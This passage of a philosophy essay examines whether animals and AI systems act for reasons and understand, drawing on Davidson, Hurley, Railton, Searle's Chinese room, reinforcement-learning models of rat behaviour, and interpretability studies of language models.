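Hurley can leave open whether animals have beliefs, because she argues that an animal can have reasons for *acting*, built from perceptions and intentions, even if it lacks conceptual abilities. By conceptual abilities she means being able to take information apart and recombine the pieces in any context, as we do when we apply the same pattern of inference to rivals and to fruit trees. She keeps two of Davidson's conditions, holism and the possibility of error, but drops his requirement that the creature have concepts or interpret others.

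Holism here means that a being can pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends. Rats that press a lever for food press less once pressing stops producing food. But they keep approaching the place where food normally arrives, even if approaching it now causes the food to be withheld. By a criterion Hurley takes from Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, the pressing is intentional and the approach is not, because only the pressing depends on whether it serves the rat's end.

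It is harder to show that an animal can make mistakes. A thermostat varies its output to reach a target, but nothing determines whether it has pursued one target badly or pursued a different one. Hurley suggests that an animal can make mistakes because its control is more complex, perhaps including simulations of what would happen if it acted differently, and because evolution has given its capacities functions that they can fail to perform. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that it is just as hard to say what makes a person's act a mistake in following one rule rather than a case of following another.

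Hurley holds that reasons may also be tied to particular settings, so that an animal has "islands of practical rationality". Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen offered two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the one that was left. She kept pointing to the fuller dish and so got less. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use, and Sheba at once began to choose the smaller number. When the sweets came back, she went back to choosing the larger amount.

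Sheba may have had a reason all along but been unable to stop herself reaching for the bigger pile. Hurley doubts this because of a later experiment that paired sweets with a numeral. Three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with numerals alone, even though the sweets were there to tempt them. The other two performed at chance, so the evidence is mixed. But Hurley needs the example only to show that reasons could be tied to a setting in this way.

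Davidson could point out that Sheba did well only with symbols that people had taught her, as he would expect if reasons depend on something like language. But the rats had no symbols. He could also say that an evolved function sets a standard an animal can fail to meet, but that the standard is not the animal's own. On this view, a rat that stops pressing a useless lever has changed what it does without thinking that it was wrong. Hurley answers that requiring the animal to conceptualise its reasons assumes what is in dispute. Her argument is stronger, because Davidson's account of action does not require agents to reflect on their beliefs each time they act, and his argument that they must be *able* to do so depends on the unsupported claim about surprise.

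### What typed answers leave out

None of Davidson's requirements is biological. In "Representation and Interpretation", one of two 1990 essays about machines in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he says that if people turned out to be made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice, this would make no difference to whether they think. But he thought the computers he knew of fell far short of meeting his requirements. He thought a chess computer doesn't want to win, because wanting to win requires a concept of winning that applies to any activity, and other desires that can compete with this one.

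His other example resembles the booking software. A computer tells travellers that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. Davidson thinks the computer does not know this, because it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. In his view, it *represents* the information without *having* it. He adds that engineers could in principle supply everything it lacks.

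The other essay is about Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson leaves out the person and asks whether the interrogator could tell from the typed answers that the machine thinks. He grants that somebody's understanding must explain sensible answers in good English, but it may be the programmer's. She may know how words connect with things and have given the machine only the connections between words, in which case the machine means nothing by "dog". Davidson concludes that typed answers are not enough *evidence* of understanding, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Searle drew from the Chinese room.

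To learn more, the interrogator has to watch the machine among things they can both perceive. She might check whether it stops saying "There's a dog here" when the dog leaves. The machine therefore needs some kind of body that visibly responds to much of what people respond to.

Davidson thinks even this may not be enough. An engineer could fit a computer with sensors and a program that make it answer "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. If the computer has never encountered a dog, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by the words. He compares it with a person who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", his name for animals that look exactly like dogs but are not. What a speaker means by a word depends on what she learned it from, so this person's word "dog" applies to cogs. When she meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", she is mistaken.

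### Swampman

Davidson had made the same point about history in a 1987 thought experiment. He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body is destroyed and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. He concludes that Swampman has no thoughts at all.

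If so, Swampman has no reasons on his first day and, by the reasons premise, performs no actions. When he ducks under a branch on his way out of the swamp, his ducking is an event but not an action.

This is hard to accept, and Davidson's claim about history does not obviously require it. A burn from a lamp is not sunburn, however much it looks like it, but it is still a burn. Similarly, nothing in Swampman's head is a memory of Davidson's friends, because they did not cause it, but some of his states might still be beliefs. He can see the branch, and the branch causes the state that makes him duck, so that state might be a belief about the branch even though he has no memories of branches. To rule this out, Davidson needs the stronger claim that nobody can have a belief about a thing without having learned about things of that kind. That claim is plausible for what Swampman means by his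 words, but less plausible for the state that makes him duck.

Davidson says in a footnote that something created by accident or artifice could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history, so the Swampman example is not an argument against artificial minds.

### A language model and a robot

Suppose we apply Davidson's requirements to a language model trained only on text and to a household robot that runs on a similar model but learned words such as "cup" by handling cups while people corrected it.

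| Requirement | Text-only language model | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| A wide network of connected information | Meets it | Meets it |
| Desires that compete with one another | Disputed | Disputed |
| The concept of error | Disputed | Disputed |
| Language | Meets it for grammar, disputed for meaning | Meets it for grammar, with a stronger case for meaning |
| Triangulation on shared objects | Fails for dogs and cups, arguably meets it for texts | Meets it for things it and people both respond to |
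| A history of dealings with what it talks about | Mostly indirect, through human writers | Meets it for cups, indirect for much else |

The model learned its connections between words from the writing of a vast number of people, whereas a programmer supplied them in Davidson's example. Many of those people had met dogs, so dogs are among the remote causes of how the model uses "dog". Davidson assumes that knowledge of dogs would figure somewhere in any such computer's history, and he does not think this is necessarily enough. He allows that people talk about many things they know only from books, but holds that in the most basic cases a thinker must have had causal contact with the things themselves.

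Texts are things in the world, so even a text-only model may have some basic cases. When a programmer and a model work on the same file, the file affects what each says about it, and each responds to the other and can correct the other. This looks like triangulation with a file in place of the table. The model may then have a better claim to mean something by "file" than by "dog". Davidson's holism makes this result awkward for him, because on that view a thinker can't have only a few beliefs. If "dog" and most of the model's other words mean nothing, "file" may mean nothing either.

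Many current models also take in photographs. A dog in front of a camera causes the picture of it, and people learn what many animals look like from pictures. Davidson says that thoughts about a kind of thing must trace back causally to "appropriate samples", which leaves open whether photographs count.

It is also unclear what would show that a model has the concept of error. Models readily say they were wrong, sometimes even when they were right. Stronger evidence would be a model that expected to find a file, discovered it was missing, and then gave up everything it had inferred from the file's being there. But this might be only a more elaborate version of what the squirrel does. Davidson would require the model to do more, though someone who thinks the squirrel has beliefs would not.

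The robot can supply most of what Davidson found missing from typed answers, since people can watch it deal with cups and find out how it learned the word. But suppose the manufacturer copies its program into a thousand new robots that have never touched a cup. Unlike Swampman's states, theirs come from another robot's dealings with cups and not from a coincidence. Davidson does not say whether a machine can inherit a history like this. If it can't, a new robot would fetch its first cup for no reason, while the original, running the same program, might fetch one for a reason.

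## Railton's account of acting for a reason without deliberating

Davidson asked what a being must have to have reasons at all, whereas Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asks how a being gets from its reasons to an act. His answer requires neither language nor the concept of belief. In *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill* (2021), he describes a teacher who is late for class and cycles to school while composing her lecture in her head. She stays upright and steers through the bends without concentrating on either. If she slows down because a bend is sharp, she seems to act for a reason without deliberating.

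### The regress of reasons

The natural view that acting for a reason requires first judging that one has a reason and then deciding to act on it seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella because the forecast says rain. On this view, she must first judge the forecast to be a reason for taking the umbrella and then decide to act on that reason. But judging and deciding also seem to be things she does. If she does them for reasons, they require an earlier judgement and decision, which require still earlier ones, and so on without end, so she could never take the umbrella.

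Railton addressed this problem in "How to Engage Reason: The Problem of Regress" (2004). The problem resembles a puzzle about logic from an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but asks Achilles why it must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too and asks again. Railton finds a similar point in David Hume. Abstract rules "do not apply themselves", he writes in *Moral Learning* (2017), so if we needed a further rule to tell us how to apply each rule, we could never apply any.

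We could try to stop the regress by denying that the judgement is an act. Perhaps it simply strikes the woman that the forecast is a reason to take her umbrella, without her *doing* anything. This would fit what McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, calls the "guidance condition", which requires that a person recognise some consideration as a reason and that this recognition motivate her. McAninch thinks that even this condition appears to lead to a vicious regress, and Carroll's story suggests why. Once the woman has recognised the reason, something still has to lead her to pick up the umbrella. If that takes a further recognition, that she ought to act on the first one, we can ask what leads her from that recognition to the action.

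So at some point a reason has to move an agent without any further step. But this doesn't distinguish being moved by a reason from a reflex, because her leg also moves without any further step when a doctor taps her knee.

### Skill and habit

Railton's "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) explains acting for a reason without deliberating in terms of skill. People can deliberate well or badly, and they have to be able to do it without first deliberating about how. On this view, deliberation depends on the kind of competence the cyclist has, so it cannot be what makes her competent.

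Railton follows psychologists who hold that skilled people have an implicit *model* of the situation. The model predicts what would happen if they moved in a certain way, guides the movement, and changes when the prediction turns out wrong. In an example Railton takes from Jonathan Birch, a mountain biker's model connects pedal pressure and the position of her weight with her speed and her path round a corner. One might object that cycling is just habit, a set of automatic links between perception and action formed by training. Railton replies in the 2021 paper that such links do not explain how athletes and musicians improvise under time pressure. Even if a skill consisted of automatic routines, something would have to select and reorder them.

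The model explains how her movements can be sensitive to reasons. If the ground is wet, her model predicts a skid at the usual speed, so she slows down. The wet ground counts in favour of slowing down, and it also explains why she does so. A knee jerk isn't sensitive to reasons, because the leg kicks the same way whether or not there is a glass table in front of it.

Skilled action of this kind may still fail Davidson's requirement that an agent know, under some description, what she is doing. Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts absorbed in an activity have no awareness of themselves. Dow (2015) replies in *Just doing what I do* that expert bodily action includes an awareness of agency. The cyclist seems to support Dow, since she could immediately say that she was riding to school if someone asked.

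### What the affective system contributes

A model that only predicts cannot guide action. The biker may predict from her model that she will skid, but she will not slow down unless she also evaluates skidding as bad. In "At the Core of Our Capacity to Act for a Reason" (2017), Railton argues that this evaluation comes from the *affective system*, the brain structures that deal with emotion and reward, such as the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. He thinks that this system builds evaluative models of situations, acts and outcomes, and that deliberation depends on these models, whereas philosophers have often treated emotion as something that disturbs reasoning. He had already argued in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) that the affective system is a flexible learner, against psychologists who traced moral intuitions to its automatic, "button-pushing" responses.

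This gives Railton a way to stop the regress. When the biker sees wet ground and feels uneasy about the corner, the unease is not something she does for a reason, so nothing has to come before it. But it is more than a reflex, because it depends on what she has learned about wet ground and on what is at stake. According to the PhilPeople abstract of his reply to critics, affect represents value and uncertainty, and directs attention, memory and inference accordingly.

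Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Comment*, list four problems that Railton expects this account to solve. One is the regress. The others are how people can be attuned to reasons without deliberating, how to tell someone's real reason from one she makes up afterwards, and how to exclude deviant causal chains. Hochstetter and Wong point out that these problems come from a causal theory like Davidson's. Philosophers who follow Anscombe would probably reject all four.

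Davidson's climber is a hard test for the account because his nerves, a form of affect, loosen his hands. So Railton cannot say that a movement is done for a reason whenever the affective system causes it. He has to say that the movement must come from an evaluation of that movement and what it would lead to. The loosening of the climber's hands does not come from such an evaluation, since it would have happened even if his model had rated letting go as the worst thing to do.

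This is an improvement on saying that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way", but Hochstetter and Wong show how much it leaves out. Emotions affect behaviour by many routes, not all of which need pass through an evaluation that directs action. In a freeze reaction, for instance, a threat directly stiffens the muscles and slows the heart, and also sharpens attention, which helps in preparing a response. Hochstetter and Wong add that any solution must include the motor system, which plans and carries out movements, and that identifying one cause of behaviour does not yet explain how an *agent* controls it. Their criticism is fair, but it mainly targets the claim that the affective system guides action by itself. Railton could give up that claim and still hold that people act for reasons by means of evaluative models.

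### Two ways to choose a lever

The idea of an evaluative model has a precise form in *reinforcement learning*, a branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward which acts to choose. Neuroscientists use it to describe animals as well. A *model-free* learner stores a single number for each act, its *cached value*, and updates that number after each attempt:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × [r − Q(a)]

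Here Q(a) is the value stored for act *a*, r is the reward the act has just brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learner keeps no record of what the reward was. If pressing a lever has a high value, the learner presses it, but the value does not represent the fact that the lever produces food.

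*Model-based control* means choosing by predicting the outcomes of the available acts and valuing those outcomes at the moment of choice:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that act *a* will lead to outcome *o*, and U(o) is how much that outcome is worth now. The chooser multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds the results. Cushman (2013) describes the difference as between attaching value to actions and attaching it to outcomes.

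Both formulas cover a single step. For longer sequences, each kind of learner also has to count the value of the situation an act leads to. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has value because it leads to coffee.

Suppose a hungry rat has two levers. The left lever delivers a food pellet on 80 per cent of presses, and a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. The right lever always delivers sugar water, which is worth 6. After long training, the cached value of each lever is close to its average reward, about 8 for the left and 6 for the right. A model-based chooser calculates the same values, 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the left lever and 1 × 6 = 6 for the right. Both methods lead the rat to press the left lever, so we cannot tell from watching it which method it uses.

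The rat then learns, away from the levers, that the pellets make it ill, so their value drops to 0. A model-based chooser calculates that the left lever is now worth 0.8 × 0 = 0 and switches at once. But a model-free learner keeps pressing, because it has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their value and its cached value is still 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers the cached value by a tenth, from 8 to 7.2, 6.48 and then 5.83.

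| | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) | Next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, after training | 8 | 6 | Left |
| Model-based, pellets now worth 0 | 0 | 6 | Right |
| Model-free, pellets now worth 0 | 8 | 6 | Left |
| Model-free, after three more presses | 5.83 | 6 | Right |

The model-free learner needs very little calculation, and in a stable world it does just as well. But during those three presses, its action no longer has anything in its favour.

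### What rats do when food loses its value

Psychologists ran this test before anyone described it with these formulas. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind free. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

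The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, even a model-free learner could have learned from the bad pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The rats pressed less without this feedback, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Hurley's rats, which pressed less when pressing no longer produced food, were sensitive to the outcome of pressing. Adams and Dickinson's rats were also sensitive to whether that outcome was worth having.

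Rats do not always behave this way. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing as before. Their pressing had apparently become a habit. The amount of training is not the only factor. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained with more than one response and more than one food remained sensitive to the food's value even after a great deal of practice. So two rats can make the same movement when only one rat's movement depends on its outcome. On Railton's account, that rat may be pressing for a reason while the other is not, though nobody could tell them apart by watching them press.

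Brain recordings suggest how rats might make such predictions. As Railton reports in *Moral Learning*, when a rat that has explored a maze comes to a fork, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down each path. If the rat chooses one and does not hear the click of a food tray opening, the activity can run back and down the other path, and the rat turns round. While rats rest, the activity also traces shortcuts they have never taken.

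These findings support the claim that rats compare possible routes before they choose, but they do not show that affect does the valuing. A complication of the lever experiments provides better evidence for that. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for sugar unless they had a chance to taste it again before the test. They apparently had to find out that it now tasted bad. In 1995, Balleine and Dickinson, with Nicola Garner, showed that rats pressed more for a food if they had received an anti-sickness drug before tasting it again. The drug presumably kept them from feeling sick, and so from learning that the food was no longer good.

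Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts it with a case in which rats did not need another taste. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When the researchers made the rats' bodies crave salt, the rats immediately went to that lever eagerly, before they had ever found salt pleasant. So an animal can sometimes work out a new value from its bodily state, without first experiencing the outcome as good or bad.

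### Is the rat responding to a reason?

A sneeze would come even if clearing out the dust were harmful. By contrast, the fact that pressing brings good food counts in favour of the rat's pressing, and the rat presses less when that stops being true. It can also weigh one outcome against another, as when it gives up pellets for sugar water. Its behaviour therefore has much of what acting for a reason requires.

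Railton's regress partly answers the objection that the rat still does not *take* anything to settle whether to press, as Hieronymi requires, and that the values merely settle what it does. If the woman with the umbrella needed a further act to adopt the forecast as her reason, she could never start, so not performing such an act cannot disqualify the rat.

But the critic can reply that perhaps someone acts for a reason only if she is able to reflect on it, even if she rarely does. The woman *could* ask whether the forecast is reliable, and she could give up her plan if it turned out to be last week's. The regress is no objection to this requirement, because she doesn't have to exercise the ability before every act. Railton needs a different argument, and his remarks about children suggest one. By 18 months, infants already help strangers without instruction or reward. At three or four, children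 often refuse to obey an adult's harmful rule, and if someone asks them why, they mention harm or unfairness. It would be odd if a child began to help for a reason only when she learned to explain it. If a child who cannot yet explain herself can act for a reason, it is harder to deny that the rat can too.

Railton says that these children's guidance comes from within and is "linked with some understanding of its point or value". He means understanding in the sense of grasping why something matters, which a child can do before she can put it into words. The rat can have only a very thin grasp of this kind. It represents what pressing will bring and how good that is, and it acts differently when either one changes.

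If understanding requires only the thin grasp in Railton's account, the understanding premise, that only a being with understanding can act for a reason, is plausible but less useful for excluding machines. A planning program also represents what its acts will bring about and how good the results are, and Patrick Butlin has argued that artificial systems which search ahead in this way act for reasons in some sense. To exclude machines, a defender of the argument from reasons has to say what the rat has that the program lacks.

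### Whether affect has to be felt

Feeling is the obvious candidate for the difference between rats and a planning program, since rats presumably feel sick and the program presumably feels nothing. If the affective system is central to acting for a reason, and affect has to be felt, then a machine without feelings cannot act for reasons, however well it plans.

Railton's argument does not establish that affect has to be felt. He appeals to the affective system because it represents value and uncertainty and uses them to guide behaviour. There is some evidence that affect can do this without being felt, even in people. In a 2005 study, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people pictures of faces too briefly for them to notice the expressions. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, although they reported no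 difference in how they felt. They might have had a faint feeling that they didn't report, so the result isn't decisive, but it is hard to explain if affect guides choice only through feelings people are aware of.

*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* found that how good or bad people felt after an outcome depended on quantities in the learning formulas, namely the reward, the prediction error and a comparison with what might have happened instead. We would expect this if feelings help to carry out the valuation, but also if the brain carries out the valuation without their help and they only accompany it.

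Feeling does not distinguish model-based control from habit either. Most people would hate to point a fake gun at a friend's face and pull the trigger, even if they knew that nothing would happen. Cushman explains such aversions by a value attached to the act itself, so they can be intense yet insensitive to the outcome. If the rat's pressing is a response to a reason because it is sensitive to outcomes, feeling alone does not make behaviour a response to a reason.

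Another worry about machines is that nothing matters to them. Haas discusses the old complaint that computers "don't give a damn". On her view, a mind cares in the relevant sense if it assesses how things are going with respect to its goals, even goals as mundane as getting coffee. She also points out that a researcher designs an artificial learner's reward to specify what she wants it to achieve, whereas an animal's own brain has to turn the taste of an apple into a reward. This difference makes it easier to say that a machine's reasons belong to the person who built it, as Davidson said of the heat-seeking missile. But it doesn't show that machines cannot care about anything, since evolution set many of our own rewards and we did not choose them.

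### Railton on machines

Philosophers who state the reasons premise cite Railton for it as well as Davidson. But Railton himself does not use it to exclude machines. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat agency as something that systems have in different degrees and respects. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist at Michigan. They list seven capacities:

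1. *Representation* of the environment, the system's own state and the things it could do.
2. *Goal-directedness*, which means having goals or values and using resources such as energy to pursue them.
3. *Expectation*, which combines the first two capacities to give each available behaviour an expected value.
4. *Decision-making*, or selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of its expected value or some other criterion.
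5. *Planning and self-monitoring* over a sequence of actions.
6. *Learning* from differences between what the system expected and what happened.
7. *Autonomy*, which is using the other six more or less without outside control.

Expectation and decision-making together come close to model-based control. Each capacity is a matter of degree, so a system has a *profile* rather than a single score. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it can only give a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a little more. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust also has these capacities only to a low degree.

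Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". A grain of sand in a current might trace the same path as the larva, but they argue that the best explanation of the larva's path is that the larva uses information and its own resources to accomplish something. This is a good reason to distinguish the larva from the sand. It is less clearly a reason to count the larva as an agent in the sense of a system that performs actions, since the body could also be said to use information and its own resources to heal a wound.

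Chai and Railton place current AI agents higher. If someone asks such an agent to buy her a cinema ticket, it might check the schedules and reviews, consider what she has liked before and make the purchase without step-by-step instructions. People still set most of these systems' goals, but Chai and Railton do not think having goals set by others is part of the general idea of agency, and they note that people and animals form and change their own goals.

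They write that chatbots lack "a unified self, consciousness, or affect" and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. Later they say, more cautiously, that there is little reason at present to think AI agents have conscious experiences, but that very little is known about what consciousness depends on. They also don't treat a unified self as necessary for agency, because companies and public institutions pursue goals and obey or break laws without having one.

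*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* bases its case against AI agency on mental states. Chai and Railton instead consider what a system can do and how its parts work together. None of their seven capacities is a capacity to act for reasons or to understand.

It is unclear how the working paper fits with Railton's earlier account. In 2017 he put affect at the core of acting for a reason, but in the working paper affect is one of the further capacities that only more sophisticated agents have. If affect has to be felt, the vacuum cleaner is an agent to some degree although it never acts for a reason, and the reasons premise is false. Railton could keep the premise by saying that any system that assigns expected values to its behaviour already has what matters about affect. The vacuum cleaner would then clean the floor for a reason, and chatbots' lack of feeling would not show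 that they do not act for reasons.

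## Whether machines lack understanding

On Railton's account, a planning program may already have a thin grasp of why things matter. If that counts as understanding, the machine premise is false. The best-known argument for the premise is older and concerns language. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program could use general information about restaurants to answer that he did not. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

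### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing. He follows a rulebook in English to work out which symbols to pass out when other symbols come in, recognising them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he does understand stories and questions in English.

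We can set out the argument in four lines:

1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Understanding a language requires grasping what its symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough for grasping what they mean.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding a language.

The Chinese room supports line 3, because Searle follows the rules without understanding any Chinese. He later gave a similar argument himself, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms".

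This conclusion is narrower than the machine premise. Searle counts our brains as machines, so he thinks some machines understand, and he allows that an artefact with a nervous system enough like ours could too. He denies only that anything understands *just because* it runs the right program. The machine premise follows only if computers also have nothing else that could produce understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wrote in 1999 that no computer, "qua computer, has anything the man does not have". But "qua computer" means considered only as something that runs a program, so a computer's hardware or its interactions with the world might still supply what the man lacks. Searle treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

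### The whole room and the robot

Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of a system. On this *systems reply*, the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

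This response assumes that nothing inside Searle could understand Chinese unless he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Cole that challenges this assumption. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons know no English, but together they could still produce a person who understands English and no Chinese. So a process could produce understanding that whoever carries it out lacks. Cole's example does not show that the system in the room understands Chinese. Searle fairly objects that the only evidence that it does is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute.

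Searle also thinks the system lacks a connection between words and the things they refer to. The part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. The *robot reply* tries to supply this connection by putting the computer inside a robot that has a camera and can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Davidson similarly requires speakers to share a world of objects.

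Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms and legs, but he knows neither fact and learns nothing about what the symbols mean. He again infers that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside doesn't, so this answer is no stronger than his answer to the systems reply. He is right that the robot reply gives up the idea that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols, since it adds causal contact with the world, but people who think that robots could understand don't need that idea.

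### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The shopper's thought that she is out of milk is about milk whether or not anybody interprets her, so its intentionality is *original*. Searle holds that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, which depends entirely on its programmers and users.

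This seems right about simple software. If a booking program stores the number 240, it is a fare because programmers and travellers use it as one, and in another program the same number could be a temperature. Searle points out that people could also treat what enters and leaves his stomach as information, but his stomach still wouldn't understand anything.

He does not think that original intentionality requires language. Unlike Davidson, he finds it natural to attribute intentionality to dogs and apes, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour without it and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. He would also attribute it to a robot that behaved just like a person, until he learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour.

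Language models make the question harder because nobody assigns meanings to most of their internal states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses *features*, patterns of activity that a model develops in training. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input described the Golden Gate Bridge, mentioned it in any of several languages, or showed a picture of it. The feature was most strongly active only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects the model's output, rather than only being active when the bridge comes up.

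Beckmann and Queloz also report a proposal by Mollo and Millière about what could make such a state represent something. On this proposal, training gives internal states functions by keeping those that help a model perform well, much as natural selection keeps useful organs. If this feature's function is to represent the bridge, it is about the bridge even if no user ever interprets it, and activating in response to another bridge is an error.

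It is hard to say which function training gave the feature. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, so the feature's function might be to track *text about* the bridge. A dog's ancestors, by contrast, benefited from catching prey, not from predicting descriptions of it. A robot that learned by fetching cups and failed in training whenever it fetched something else would more plausibly have states that are about cups.

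### Three things people call understanding

Suppose a sign beside a frozen lake reads "Thin ice". A skater may understand in three ways:

- She may grasp what the words mean.
- She may have a usable model of how ice behaves, so that she can predict what will happen if she steps on it.
- She may see that the thinness of the ice counts against skating.

Either of these can occur without the other. A visitor who can't read the sign may see from the colour of the ice that it would break, and stay off for that reason. A reckless skater may read the sign and know that the ice would break, but not see this as a reason to stay off.

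Searle's argument is about grasping what words mean, whereas the argument from reasons is about seeing that a consideration favours an act. The visitor can see that without understanding the words, and Searle's own view of dogs suggests that seeing it may not require language. It does seem to require original intentionality, because nobody can treat the thinness of the ice as a reason not to skate unless some state of hers is about the ice.

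The Chinese room supports the argument from reasons only if it shows that running a program never gives a system states that are about anything. Searle draws this stronger conclusion, but the thought experiment directly shows only that a man can run the program without understanding Chinese, and his own thoughts are about many things. This weaker conclusion would matter most for a text-only language model, which has access to ice only through words.

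Seeing that thin ice is a reason not to skate also requires some idea of what would happen if one did, and therefore a model of how things work. This is the kind of understanding that researchers can test for most directly.

### Looking for a model inside the machine

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Isaac Newton could explain their orbits by a force and apply the same law to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would also move from predicting orbits to a general law. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

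They then trained it further, on a small sample of the true forces, to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have found this easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got nonsense, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance. They also got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The network behaved as if it used a collection of local tricks instead of a general law.

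Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa's team had set up the task. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force.

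This shows that a network trained on prediction can learn how things work. But the researchers chose the restriction that led the network to Newton's law, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a network will find such a law without help. It also shows that the same data can support two different usable models. The ellipses are enough to predict an orbit, but not to work out what a new force would do.

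Other researchers try to read a model of the world directly from a network's internal activity. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that even small language models can keep track of people and objects in stories better than human readers. It also finds earlier evidence for internal models inconsistent. For example, networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal representations of the board. But when Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes yet still implied the right legal moves. The networks had apparently recovered just enough of the board to predict which moves could come next.

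Accurate decoding of a language model's activity can also mislead us about what the model is doing. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a separate program, a decoder, that recovered the state of a story's world from a language model's activity with 98.1 per cent accuracy. The decoder reached 98.5 per cent when it received only the model's initial encoding of the words in each sentence, before the model had processed them in context. The decoder could track the story by itself, so its accuracy did not show that the language model was tracking it.

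Beckmann and Queloz think the evidence supports a mixed picture. Some networks first memorise their training examples and, after much more training, suddenly begin to solve new ones. Their internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced the memorised cases. But shallow shortcuts survive alongside such rules in the same model. If this is right, we should ask whether a machine understands a particular subject, and expect the answer to vary by subject.

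### Abstraction tests since Wong's paper

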